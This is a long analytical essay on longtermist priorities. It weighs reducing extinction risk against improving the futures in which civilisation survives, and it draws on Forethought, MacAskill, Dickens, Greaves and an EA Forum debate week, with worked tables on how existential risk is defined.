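If no moral facts exist independently of us, convergence has to come from reflection itself. The usual model is reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our general principles and our judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The result may depend on where we start and which conflicts we resolve first.

One well-known conflict in population ethics shows how. Many people are inclined to accept three claims:

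- Adding people with lives worth living, without harming anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.
- Making a population more equal, while also raising its total and average well-being, makes the outcome better.
- An enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is worse than ten billion very happy people.

We can get from the ten billion to the enormous population by repeatedly adding people and then equalizing, and no step is a change for the worse according to the first two claims. The three claims therefore can't all be true if "better than" works in the ordinary way. Someone who became committed to the first two early on might give up the third, while someone who started from the third might give up one of the others. Both could end up with consistent views and no factual errors, but they would want very different futures.

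Even if everyone accepted classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, they would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences, many of which nobody has ever had, were best, and on which physical structures produced them most efficiently. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters" and thinks that shared human preferences are far too weak to fix them all. Present agreement is poor evidence that they could. People who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten meters, but far apart after a hundred miles. We also agree most readily about goods such as health, which are useful on almost any view. A life designed for maximum pleasure and a life designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible might both start with good health but have little else in common.

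A defender of convergence can reply that the same reasoning undermines confidence in our present values, because they also depend on which arguments and examples we happened to meet first. If another society considers these in a different order and reaches different values, it is not obvious that we are in a position to call its future a shortfall.

One response is to keep judging the future by what we ourselves would endorse on reflection, and admit that someone with another starting point would use another scale. Flourishing would then be low on almost everyone's scale, but there would be no single figure for it. Alternatively, we could accept many results of careful reflection as good. More futures would then count as good, and Flourishing would be higher. MacAskill leans partly toward this second response. He expects that if different kinds of beings do not converge, his own considered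 values would be closer to common sense and less concerned with the cosmos, so he thinks less is at stake in those worlds.

### What the historical record shows

Huemer (2016) makes the best-known historical case for convergence in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He argues that societies have moved toward liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country in 1800 was a real democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

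He argues that we would expect this pattern if liberalism is true and people can dimly perceive that it is. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbors see a little further toward the truth and persuade others, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for example, defended religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Once his readers had accepted toleration for believers, it was easier for them to accept it for everyone.

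Huemer's argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a statistical test. Some of his data measure behavior, and better policing can lower a murder rate without any change in values. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts the liberal trend but thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests and partly a product of selective evidence and a Western perspective. He explains the trend without appealing to moral truth. Societies have come to share technologies and economic systems, people have learned from past disasters and tried to make their views consistent, and liberal norms help large, connected societies cooperate. Huemer asks how so many separate trends could move in the same direction by coincidence. Hopster replies that they aren't separate, because a change in one influences the others.

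Whether the trend toward liberal values will continue depends on what is causing it. It may continue if people are discovering moral truths, but if liberal values spread because they suit industrial economies, it may end when human labor loses its economic value. Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church, under pressure from the US government, gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

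Past progress also depended heavily on people who could speak up for themselves. Enslaved people, women and colonized nations protested, organized and fought. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day can't do this, nor can people who never come into existence. Digital minds might also be unable to complain if their designers built them that way. Forethought adds that a total utilitarian could regard much of modern history as regress. Factory farming has emerged since 1900, and if the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, more than a billion people might now be living in a rich democracy.

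Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) found that countries moved apart on 27 of 40 questions about values in the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They compared national averages on the 40 values questions that appeared in all seven rounds, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

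This is strong evidence against the idea that wealth and global contact are already bringing the world's values together, but weaker evidence against Huemer, because countries can all move in the same direction and still grow further apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev also found that values had become more alike within regions, and that the worldwide divergence slowed in later survey rounds. Four decades are too few to show whether the slower countries will catch up. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports a similarly mixed result for 150 rules of everyday behavior.

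Even complete agreement on liberal values would leave most of the relevant questions open. Equality, dignity and peace are compatible with both the common-sense utopia and a settled galaxy, and they do not determine which is better or by how much.

### Compromise in place of agreement

People who never agree may still all get most of what they want. Forethought considers this the most likely route to a mostly great future. It requires only that a minority, perhaps holding as little as a millionth of all power, reaches the correct view and wants to act on it. That minority can then help bring about such a future through moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering.

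The gains could be enormous when people want different things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, which would give it everything it wanted, and leave every other galaxy within reach to the minority.

Trade helps much less when people value additional resources just as much however many they already have. If two such groups each control half of all resources, and each group's ideal is worthless to the other, each gets 50% of what it wants and has nothing to gain by swapping. They do better if they can find a hybrid that both value. For example, a society of beings who are both blissful and wise might give people who care only about bliss, and people who care only about wisdom, 80% of what they want. Groups whose values seem similar may have the least to trade. Two people who want the universe to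 worship different gods can't find a hybrid that satisfies both, though either could compromise with an environmentalist.

If the correct view has no ceiling, much depends on how many resources its supporters start with. Forethought guesses that altruists would be roughly ten times as common among people with insatiable wants as among people in general. If 1% of people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of those with insatiable wants. These altruists would still have to agree with one another and hold the correct view.

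Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for total control, and suggests that tolerance, democracy and global governance would make compromise easier. But bargaining creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. At the upper end of MacAskill's estimate, suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. If that is right, a civilization that spent 5% of its resources carrying out such threats would cancel the good done with another 50% of its resources. Compromise can also fail if a small group holds all the power and none of its members support the correct view, or if a majority bans things that only a minority values.

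### Who is left to reflect

These arguments mostly assume that people will decide how the future goes. Under competitive selection, the outcome may depend more on who is still around to decide. Robin Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) argues that people may choose to live by their present values and not compete, but they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behavior. In the earlier example of eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers, the eudaemonic agents have centuries to think and reach agreement before they lose their majority. If each round of growth lasts a week, they have only nine years.

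Selection does not always favor the worse values. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) rejects the picture of a world sliding toward cutthroat competition without empathy, and his median expectation is a future much more altruistic than the present. Forethought describes one possible mechanism, in which people who care about the distant future as much as the present have more reason to save, so their share of wealth may grow. In the example, patient altruists who reinvested all their income would grow at 3% a year, as fast as the fitness-maximizers. But they would have to put off everything they valued, and if they started spending a third of their income while the competition continued, they would lose ground as quickly as the eudaemonic agents do.

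A patient investor may not have good values, and may simply want a larger collection of galaxies or hold a mistaken ideology. If lock-in comes early, patience will also have too little time to make a difference. *Should we expect the future to be good?* challenges all three premises of Christiano's argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

Bostrom argues that evolution's past success in turning simple replicators into beings who love and make music doesn't support optimism about where it will lead. Only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have observers, so we would see the same success even if it were extremely rare.

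Selection may produce convergence on a poor outcome. If one way of life outcompetes all others, every society may end up alike, regardless of what its members would have concluded on reflection. An observer who measured only agreement would count this as a success. Agreement on good values could prevent this by producing a singleton, but only if it came before selection had removed most of the people who held those values.

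Compromise also has to be reached early for the same reason, because what people can get in a bargain depends on what they can offer. Early in the drift, the eudaemonic agents could set most of the terms. By year 1,000, they would have almost nothing to offer agents who always want more resources and have no use for music.

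## Whether the long-run trajectory can be improved

Someone can accept that large shortfalls are bad, permanent and likely, and still think we should focus on preventing extinction, because nobody knows how to improve the distant future. Forethought concedes that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it probably fails for this reason.

Such work aims at a trajectory change. Beckstead used the term in his post on astronomical waste for any lasting change in how the world develops, and he counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case. Writers now usually reserve it for lasting changes in how good the future is that don't come from changing the chance of existential catastrophe. The change must last extremely long, matter morally, and not be something that would have happened anyway a little later. For example, a scientist who finds a cure ten years early has done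 a great deal of good but probably hasn't changed the trajectory.

Caste in India nearly meets these conditions on a historical timescale. Its rules have limited whom people marry for well over a thousand years, and many other societies have had nothing comparable. But nobody seems to have introduced caste to shape the distant future, so it is evidence that social arrangements can last, but much weaker evidence that anyone can choose which ones will.

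### Two ways to change the value of the future

MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let b be a baseline action, such as wasting the time or money in question, and let x be the action under consideration. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the gain from choosing x over b is

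ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

In the earlier case of a strong world government that ends the threat of bioterrorism, P rises from 0.99 to 1, and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government makes things worse by 0.04. It would be worth having if it reduced the future's value by less than 1%, or if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

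Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This could be true even if surviving futures differ enormously in value, as long as no action open to us has much influence on which one we get. A defender of Maxipok can therefore rely solely on the claim that we have little such influence.

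The world-government case stipulates the 5% loss, but real governments would have to estimate it. If they thought there was a 20% chance of the loss and an 80% chance of no long-run difference, the expected loss would be 1%, just enough to cancel the benefit. If they thought the alternative to the loss was a 5% gain, they would have to be more than 60% sure of the loss to justify refusing. They would therefore need some reliable evidence about the direction of the effect, though not certainty about the distant future.

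MacAskill and Assadi propose changing when lock-in happens and improving what people lock in. To change the timing, governments could agree to limit the computing power used for AI, require later generations to renew treaties on digital rights, or temporarily ban acquiring resources in space. Improving what people lock in could involve, for example, spreading power across the institutions that govern AGI or encouraging wide moral reflection beforehand.

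Dickens adds several possibilities, including spreading concern for animals and other neglected beings, and reforming institutions to consider future citizens. He also suggests that preventing global catastrophes might be the most effective way to avoid a disappointing future, since civilization could survive a disaster but become less altruistic. Preventing catastrophes would then have both existential and trajectory impact.

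### Why progress may be hard

Most people don't want to die, so there is a large unmet demand for protection against extinction. Forethought illustrates this with the value of a statistical life, which the US government sets at about $10 million based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. A 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans would save 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at that rate. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thinks part of this demand will lead to action as the dangers become clearer.

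Hardly anyone has a comparable wish for distant galaxies to be put to their best use. Advocates would have to persuade people to care about something new, which is harder than informing them of a danger to themselves. Some proposals would also meet opposition. For instance, if AI systems turn out to deserve welfare rights, the people who profit from their labor will have a reason to oppose those rights.

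A single company, foundation or country can help reduce many threats to survival, for example by stockpiling protective equipment, building bunkers, developing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air, or funding research on aligning AI. Forethought sees fewer such options for improving the future. Rights for AI systems and the division of space require regulation, often across borders, so success depends on changing many other people's decisions.

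Work done now may also be badly timed. Some of these decisions will arise well into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. By then, AI systems may be able to do far more and better research on them than people can today, and earlier work may have become irrelevant. Other decisions may arise before a new field is ready to inform them. AI safety took many years to develop, and a new field that needed as long might mature only after superintelligence had arrived. In August 2025, Forethought judged that work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away (August 2028 or later). It thinks issues that arise late often deserve a large discount, but that even a 90% discount can leave the expected value of working on them very high.

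Early action is also more likely to have effects that nobody can foresee. A temporary ban on acquiring resources in space could give everyone time to think, but it would speed up the drift it was meant to prevent if eudaemonic agents obeyed it and fitness-maximizers ignored it. Such doubts can greatly reduce the expected value of an action without making it worthless. If a campaign has a 55% chance of improving the future by some amount and a 45% chance of worsening it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of that amount.

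### Why later people could not do it instead

Dickens raises a more general difficulty. If civilization never achieves an astronomically good outcome, then the future people who wanted one were unable to bring it about, and it is unclear why we should expect to succeed where they could not. Dickens considers this a strong argument and thinks it favors investing money now for altruists to spend later, when they may have more power. He offers three replies to it.

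Civilization may have inertia, making its course harder to change as it grows. Dickens notes that this favors acting now only if inertia grows faster than invested money. Suppose investments earn 5% a year and the cost of a given change rises by 3% a year. After a century, the money would buy almost seven times as much change as it would today. If the two rates were reversed, it would buy about a seventh as much. The comparison assumes that the money stays under altruists' control for the whole century.

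Another reply is that we may live at a time of unusual influence, perhaps because values will soon lock in. If so, later people may fail to improve the long-run trajectory because people alive today will already have determined it. This answers the challenge directly, but only for someone who already expects early lock-in.

The remaining reply is that work on existential risk may have the same weakness. The risk could stay high for a long time, and each reduction might last only decades or centuries before new dangers arose. In that case, preventing a catastrophe this century would also secure less of the future than it appears to. This reply defends work on shortfalls only by comparison, since it gives no reason to expect such work to succeed. It also fails if the danger is concentrated in the next few decades and falls sharply afterwards.

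A simpler reply to Dickens's challenge applies to value-eroding drift. The challenge concerns later people who want a better future but cannot get it. Drift reduces their number or their share of resources, so the earliest agents are in the best position to act. They still need some way to restrain competition, and no charity or single state could establish Bostrom's singleton.

### How much harder it would have to be

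Forethought multiplies three factors to estimate how much good an extra dollar does:

- Scale is the value of solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness determines how large a percentage increase the dollar buys. An extra $1 million doubles the effort in a field that spends $1 million a year, but adds only 1% in a field that spends $100 million.

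It guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out.

The scale advantage of 36 to 1 derived earlier would then disappear at different points, depending on how neglected Flourishing is.

| Scale advantage of Flourishing | Break-even if both are equally neglected | Break-even if Flourishing is 10 times as neglected | Break-even if Flourishing is 100 times as neglected |
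|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Surviving 65%, Flourishing 50%) | 1.9 times less tractable | 19 times | 190 times |
| 36 (Surviving 80%, Flourishing 10%) | 36 times less tractable | 360 times | 3,600 times |
| 100 (Forethought's overall judgment) | 100 times less tractable | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

If Flourishing has a scale advantage of 36, it stays ahead of Surviving even under the least favorable combination in Forethought's ranges, where it is 10 times as neglected but 100 times less tractable. An extra dollar spent on Flourishing then does 3.6 times as much good as one spent on Surviving. If the scale advantage is 1.9, the same combination makes work on Surviving about five times better.

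All these inputs are judgments. Forethought calls its neglectedness estimate a rough guess and tractability the least certain parameter. If its figures were exact, an extra dollar spent on Flourishing would do roughly 100 times as much good, but Forethought sensibly concludes only that the two are at least comparable and that people should work on both. The estimates also aren't independent, because low public interest in the distant future makes the work both neglected and difficult.

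Forethought argues that tractability rarely differs by more than about a factor of 100 between problems that seem tractable at all. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If a problem is ten times more tractable, a single doubling would solve all of it, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy.

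But the argument assumes that extra effort helps at least a little. A critic who thinks our actions have no predictable effect on the distant future would reject that assumption and expect the tenth doubling of effort to achieve no more than the first. Forethought replies that hopeless problems are usually either impossible in principle, like building a perpetual motion machine, or offer no plan of attack, like time travel, and it thinks its proposed areas of work are neither. That is plausible for getting a treaty signed, but less clearly so for predicting what the treaty will do over millions of years.

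### The record of AI safety and biosecurity

One reason for hope is that AI safety and biosecurity once looked just as unpromising. Forethought's writers recall that people who wanted to work on AI takeover, or donate to prevent it, had almost no options beyond two small research organizations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The writers were themselves very skeptical that anyone could make progress. Research then clarified what might help, advances in machine learning gave researchers real systems to study, and there are now dozens of new organizations that can use money and staff.

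A reader of Forethought's newsletter reasonably responded to this account by asking whether all that effort had made anyone safer. More organizations and better research are evidence that people can find something to do, but they do not measure how far the risk has fallen. Forethought also chose two fields that grew. Many other speculative causes may have attracted early enthusiasts and then failed to grow, and a fair test would count them too.

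Still, the precedent suggests that something can be done about a problem even when nobody yet knows what. AI safety researchers began with what Forethought calls "baby" versions of the problem, studying present-day models in the hope that their methods would carry over to superintelligent ones. Work on the long-run trajectory may be able to start in a similar way. Developers already have to decide what values to give their models, and governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, which could set a precedent for other star systems. Because few people have firm views on such questions yet, a sensible proposal might meet little resistance.

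Ignorance about tractability is also a reason to investigate it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that work on Flourishing is useless and a 10% chance that it closes the same percentage of its gap as equal effort on Surviving. If closing that percentage of the Flourishing gap is worth 36 times as much, work on Flourishing would still do 3.6 times as much good on average, and a small study that revealed which case is true could prevent much wasted effort. Dickens is more cautious, giving a one-in-three chance that investigating whether to prioritize disappointing futures does more good at the margin than working directly on existential risk.

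A pilot project could show within a few years whether governments will adopt a renewal clause. But nobody could observe whether the clause improved the next million years, so a judgment about that would still depend on theory.

### The Existential Choices Debate Week

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a debate on these priorities from March 17 to 23, 2025. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked members whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. "Extra effort" meant the next talented person or funder with no existing preference. Members voted by placing an icon on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement that preventing extinction was better. They could add a comment and change their vote during the week. The event page, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, also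 announced a written symposium with MacAskill, Mogensen, Tyler John, Greg Colbourn and Michael St Jules.

The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, without an average or a count. Among commenters whose votes appeared beside their remarks, nearly twice as many disagreed as agreed. But commenters may not be typical of voters, and the forum's readers are not typical of the public.

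The wording also makes the votes hard to interpret. "Our extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. An AI that killed every human and built its own lasting civilization would count as survival, so most work on preventing AI takeover counted as improving the future. A member could therefore vote strongly against prioritizing extinction prevention because they wanted to stop AI from killing everyone. One member told Tremlett that he had ignored this definition when he voted because it completely changed the ordinary meaning of the statement.

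Several members who favored preventing extinction did so mainly because they doubted other work could succeed. One of them, Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Nick Laing argued that technology, politics and economics change so unpredictably that the effect of today's work fades almost to nothing within about twenty years. He asked for examples of work from twenty years ago that was aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. He thought preventing a one-off catastrophe was a more realistic goal, because people could take concrete steps against it now.

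Laing's request is reasonable, but an influence that lasted twenty years would be little evidence about whether one could last a million, and finding no such influence would not rule out the new means of lock-in described earlier. He also compares a single event, preventing one engineered pandemic, with the ongoing process of steering a civilization. The event is easier to picture, but civilization also has to survive every later danger. Another member, lilly, made this point against work on extinction. She wanted projects that would reduce the risk over the long term and had seen few that seemed likely to.

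Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the best research on improving the future but expected most of the work people would actually do for that reason to be confused or doomed. This matters for Forethought's estimates because a few excellent projects could justify a small field without showing that the next donor or researcher should join it. By contrast, Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, so thoughtful people might influence decisions that lock in the future's course.

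David Manheim challenged the debate's premise in a post, listed in *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), on whether increasing the value of futures is tractable. He commented that there would be something meaningful to discuss only if we had some tractable way to influence future AI systems. jackva doubted that settling the question would help anyone choose, because few projects predictably promote survival or flourishing without the other. A contributor quoted on the forum's event page likewise thought activities serving both purposes had more leverage than those aimed only at a better future. If they are right, the choice between Surviving and Flourishing matters less in practice than the ratios suggest.

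### Whether extinction is easier to agree on

Participants also argued that people with very different values can cooperate to prevent extinction but will disagree about any positive goal. Tremlett pointed out that futures he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, and he felt uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one. He thought that most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, and he had seen no other proposal with such wide support. Ozzie Gooen worried that the alternative would become a contest for resources, in which securing an extra 5% of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5% less for everyone else.

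The claim is roughly right about public opinion, since almost everyone wants to avoid being killed. It holds less well among people who have thought about the long-term future. Some participants expected future suffering to outweigh future happiness, so preventing extinction seemed harmful or at best doubtful to them. One participant thought survival was good, but not robustly so, and that improving the future would be more robustly good if anyone could do it. People may also agree less than they seem to, because some may want to save *Homo sapiens* while others would be satisfied with happy artificial successors.

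As with extinction, hardly anyone wants a permanent tyranny, a world of joyless laborers, or vast numbers of digital minds in agony. Niplav, who favored work on extinction, argued that many moral views give much more weight to preventing bad outcomes than to producing good ones. That is a reason to prioritize preventing extinction over securing a settled galaxy rather than a common-sense utopia, but not over preventing a drift into misery.

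Some trajectory changes require no agreement on a final goal. For example, a treaty that expires unless people renew it leaves the decision to later generations, who may know more. Niplav thought that work which took moral progress seriously and avoided lock-in would end up similar to work on preventing extinction anyway. But avoiding lock-in can conflict with preventing extinction, as in the world-government case, where the safest arrangement also entrenches authoritarian control. People could agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether to accept that government.

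### Tractability and risk estimates

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an outcome without knowing whether a donor can prevent it. Suppose a forecaster gives severe drift a 10% chance and then learns that no project available today could affect it. Donors should put their money elsewhere, but the forecaster has no reason to lower the 10% or to decide that drift would be less bad. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone will shut down, even though nobody has a good plan for preventing that.

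What future people will be able to do, however, affects how likely permanent drift is. Drift is less likely if they understand competitive selection and can restrain it. Someone who dismisses work on drift because nobody will ever be able to stop it therefore has a reason to give drift a higher probability.

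## Whether one estimate can cover both outcomes

A forecaster who gives severe drift some probability can add it to the chance of extinction and publish a single figure for existential risk. The objection is that nobody can interpret such a figure. People with very different moral views can agree on whether intelligent life from Earth has died out. But to say whether a surviving civilization has fallen catastrophically short, they need a theory of value, a benchmark to measure the loss against, and a threshold for how much loss counts as catastrophic. Forecasters who disagree about any of these may publish the same number for different reasons, or different numbers while expecting the same future.

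### Why extinction is easier to define

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a 2015 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. In an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that this definition depends entirely on what "value" means. The reader suggested that an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. The reader argued that expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder", whereas a threat of extinction doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. One of the authors replied that they had deliberately left value subjective, but granted that the extinction definition has the advantage of avoiding this problem.

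Even deciding whether extinction has occurred takes some judgment. If uploads replaced everyone, two forecasters who accepted Greaves's definition could still disagree because one thought uploads had experiences and the other didn't. But such disputes affect only some cases.

Most cases of shortfall are disputed. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that it is unclear how much welfare a civilization has to lose before the loss qualifies as an existential catastrophe. The wide definition also presupposes a position in ethics. If a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies has suffered an existential catastrophe, then so has one in which everyone comes to reject the total view and sees no reason to settle space. Arepo favors a total view but thinks it is a mistake to build one into the vocabulary.

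Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by the loss of enormous amounts of value relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share, although the field claims to speak for humanity. This is a good reason to state the assumptions behind an estimate, but a weaker reason to count only extinction, because a permanent world dictatorship would be a disaster by nearly anyone's values.

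### One forecast, several existential risks

Suppose a forecaster thinks four outcomes are possible and has settled on a theory of value that gives each outcome a definite value, expressed as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Near-zero futures only | Loses over 90% of the best | Loses over half of the best | Loses over half of the expected value |
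|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0% | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Ruinous drift | 20% | 4% | – | counts | counts | counts |
| Large shortfall | 30% | 40% | – | – | counts | – |
| Near-best future | 40% | 95% | – | – | – | – |
| **Existential risk** | | | **10%** | **30%** | **60%** | **30%** |

The forecaster can truthfully report an existential risk of 10%, 30% or 60% without changing any belief about the future. The last column instead measures losses against the forecast's expected value, which is 50.8% of the value of the best future. A future must be worth less than 25.4% of the best to lose over half of that expected value, so the large shortfall no longer counts.

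With a threshold, the change in existential risk can also be out of proportion to the improvement that caused it. Suppose the rule is a loss of over 90% of the best future's value, and someone finds a way to raise the value of the ruinous future from 4% to 9.9%. That adds 1.18 percentage points to the expected value of the future, but the existential risk stays at 30%. A further rise to 10.1% adds only 0.04 points and cuts the existential risk to 10%.

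Arepo would reserve categories for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, and avoid them for things that differ mainly in size, such as mountains and hills. Extinction and survival seem to differ in kind, but a future worth 9.9% differs only slightly in value from one worth 10.1%.

In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson explains why the threshold may also be useless for making decisions. On one natural definition, an outcome is catastrophic if its utility is at or below some fixed level. But anyone who maximizes expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, without using that level. Such a person would use the 50.8% but gain nothing from the existential risk figure.

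Some definitions of catastrophe would exclude slow drift, however much it destroyed. Stefánsson quotes the jurist Richard Posner, who defines a catastrophe as an event that produces a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. People ordinarily use the word in a similar way. Austrians regarded a train accident in Kaprun that killed 155 people as a catastrophe. Far more people die on Austria's roads in a year, but nobody calls those deaths a catastrophe, because they accumulate gradually, as the harm from slow drift would.

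### Measuring the loss by realized value, expected value or potential

Greaves compares three ways to define a catastrophe by the value lost. The simplest, based on realized value, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, we can never be certain at the time whether one has happened, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may turn out to be brief. The definition can also pick out the wrong event. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change who meets whom and which people are born, and this may lead to a totalitarian takeover a century later. Helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds arguably a little strange.

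The definition she prefers uses expected value. Let C be the event in question and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future before we suppose that anything has happened, and the subscripts mark its expected value if C or X occurs. The fraction α is the threshold. Greaves says it might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is desirable because the concept is vague in the same way. She would also require the loss to be permanent.

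In the forecast above, an event that made the 4% future certain would destroy 92% of the expected value, enough to count at both thresholds. Making the 40% future certain would destroy 21%, which is too little to count at either threshold.

The formula specifies painless extinction because it uses extinction as a baseline for measuring the future's value. An extinction that came after years of agony could therefore be a loss of more than 100% of that value. The formula also assumes that the future has a higher expected value than painless extinction. If it were lower, the right-hand side would be negative, and an event that changed nothing would qualify as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who doesn't think early extinction would be bad therefore needs another benchmark.

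The third approach, which Bostrom and Ord use, is based on lost potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys it, since some remote chance of recovery nearly always remains. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition leaves out dictatorships and other outcomes that are bad because people will not act well. Greaves concludes that the most sensible reading of "potential" is expected value.

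These definitions can give different totals even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worthless world dictatorship and, if it arises, a 30% chance that people overthrow it early and recover everything. A tally of realized losses should include 7%, the chance that the dictatorship arises and nobody overthrows it. The takeover destroys 70% of the expected value, so a tally of expected losses should include the full 10% if α is 50%, but nothing if α is 90%. If potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship should add nothing to the tally.

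Another drawback of using expected value as the benchmark is that it falls as the forecaster becomes more pessimistic. Suppose a pessimist gives extinction a 10% chance, the 4% future an 85% chance, and the 40% future a 5% chance. The expected value is then only 5.4% of the best. The 4% future retains most of that, so only extinction counts as a catastrophe, and the pessimist's existential risk is 10%, compared with 30% for the more hopeful forecaster in the table. For the pessimist, an event that secured the 40% future would be an existential eucatastrophe. If the benchmark is instead the best feasible future, with a threshold of half, the 40% future counts as a catastrophe and the pessimist's existential risk is 100%.

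Greaves's definition explicitly depends on who is evaluating and when, because different people have different evidence. That is reasonable for one person thinking through a decision, but it can make published estimates hard to compare in a table, since each forecaster may be using a different benchmark.

### Pooling estimates of different outcomes

The problem already affects published comparisons. Dickens searched for long-range estimates of existential catastrophe to compare with his own figures for disappointing futures and found three.

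| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | The human race goes extinct | Next five centuries | About 30% at best |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | An existential disaster of any class | No end date | At least 25% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Humanity fails to fulfill its potential | No end date | About 50% |

Dickens concluded that existential catastrophe has a probability of around 25–50% and that the estimates agree to within a factor of two. But Leslie estimated only the risk of extinction over five centuries. If the danger stayed constant, his 30% would rise to 51% over a thousand years. Bostrom gave a minimum and said his best estimate might be considerably higher. His classes of existential risk include "whimpers", so his figure already covers some drift.

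Ord's figure is the hardest to interpret. He gave even odds that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. As Dickens points out in a note, this leaves no room for a future that avoids catastrophe but falls short of that. Ord either thought such futures had a negligible probability or counted them as catastrophes.

Dickens tried to work out how much of Ord's 50% total risk disappointing futures might represent. Ord put the risk for this century at one in six, about a third of that total. Only one of his categories, "other anthropogenic risks", could include disappointing futures, and he put it at one in 50 for the century. Tripling that to match the total gives 6%. Dickens then rejected this estimate because a failure to achieve something does not happen on a particular date. He suggested as an upper bound that all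 of the risk after this century might come from disappointing futures. They could therefore make up anywhere from almost none of Ord's 50% to about 33 percentage points of it.

Drift is easier to date than other disappointments if it has a point of no return. According to Convergence Analysis, Ord counts a slow catastrophe such as climate change as falling within the century if the outcome becomes unavoidable by then. A forecaster could date competitive selection the same way, but would have to say so, because the damage might not appear for thousands of years.

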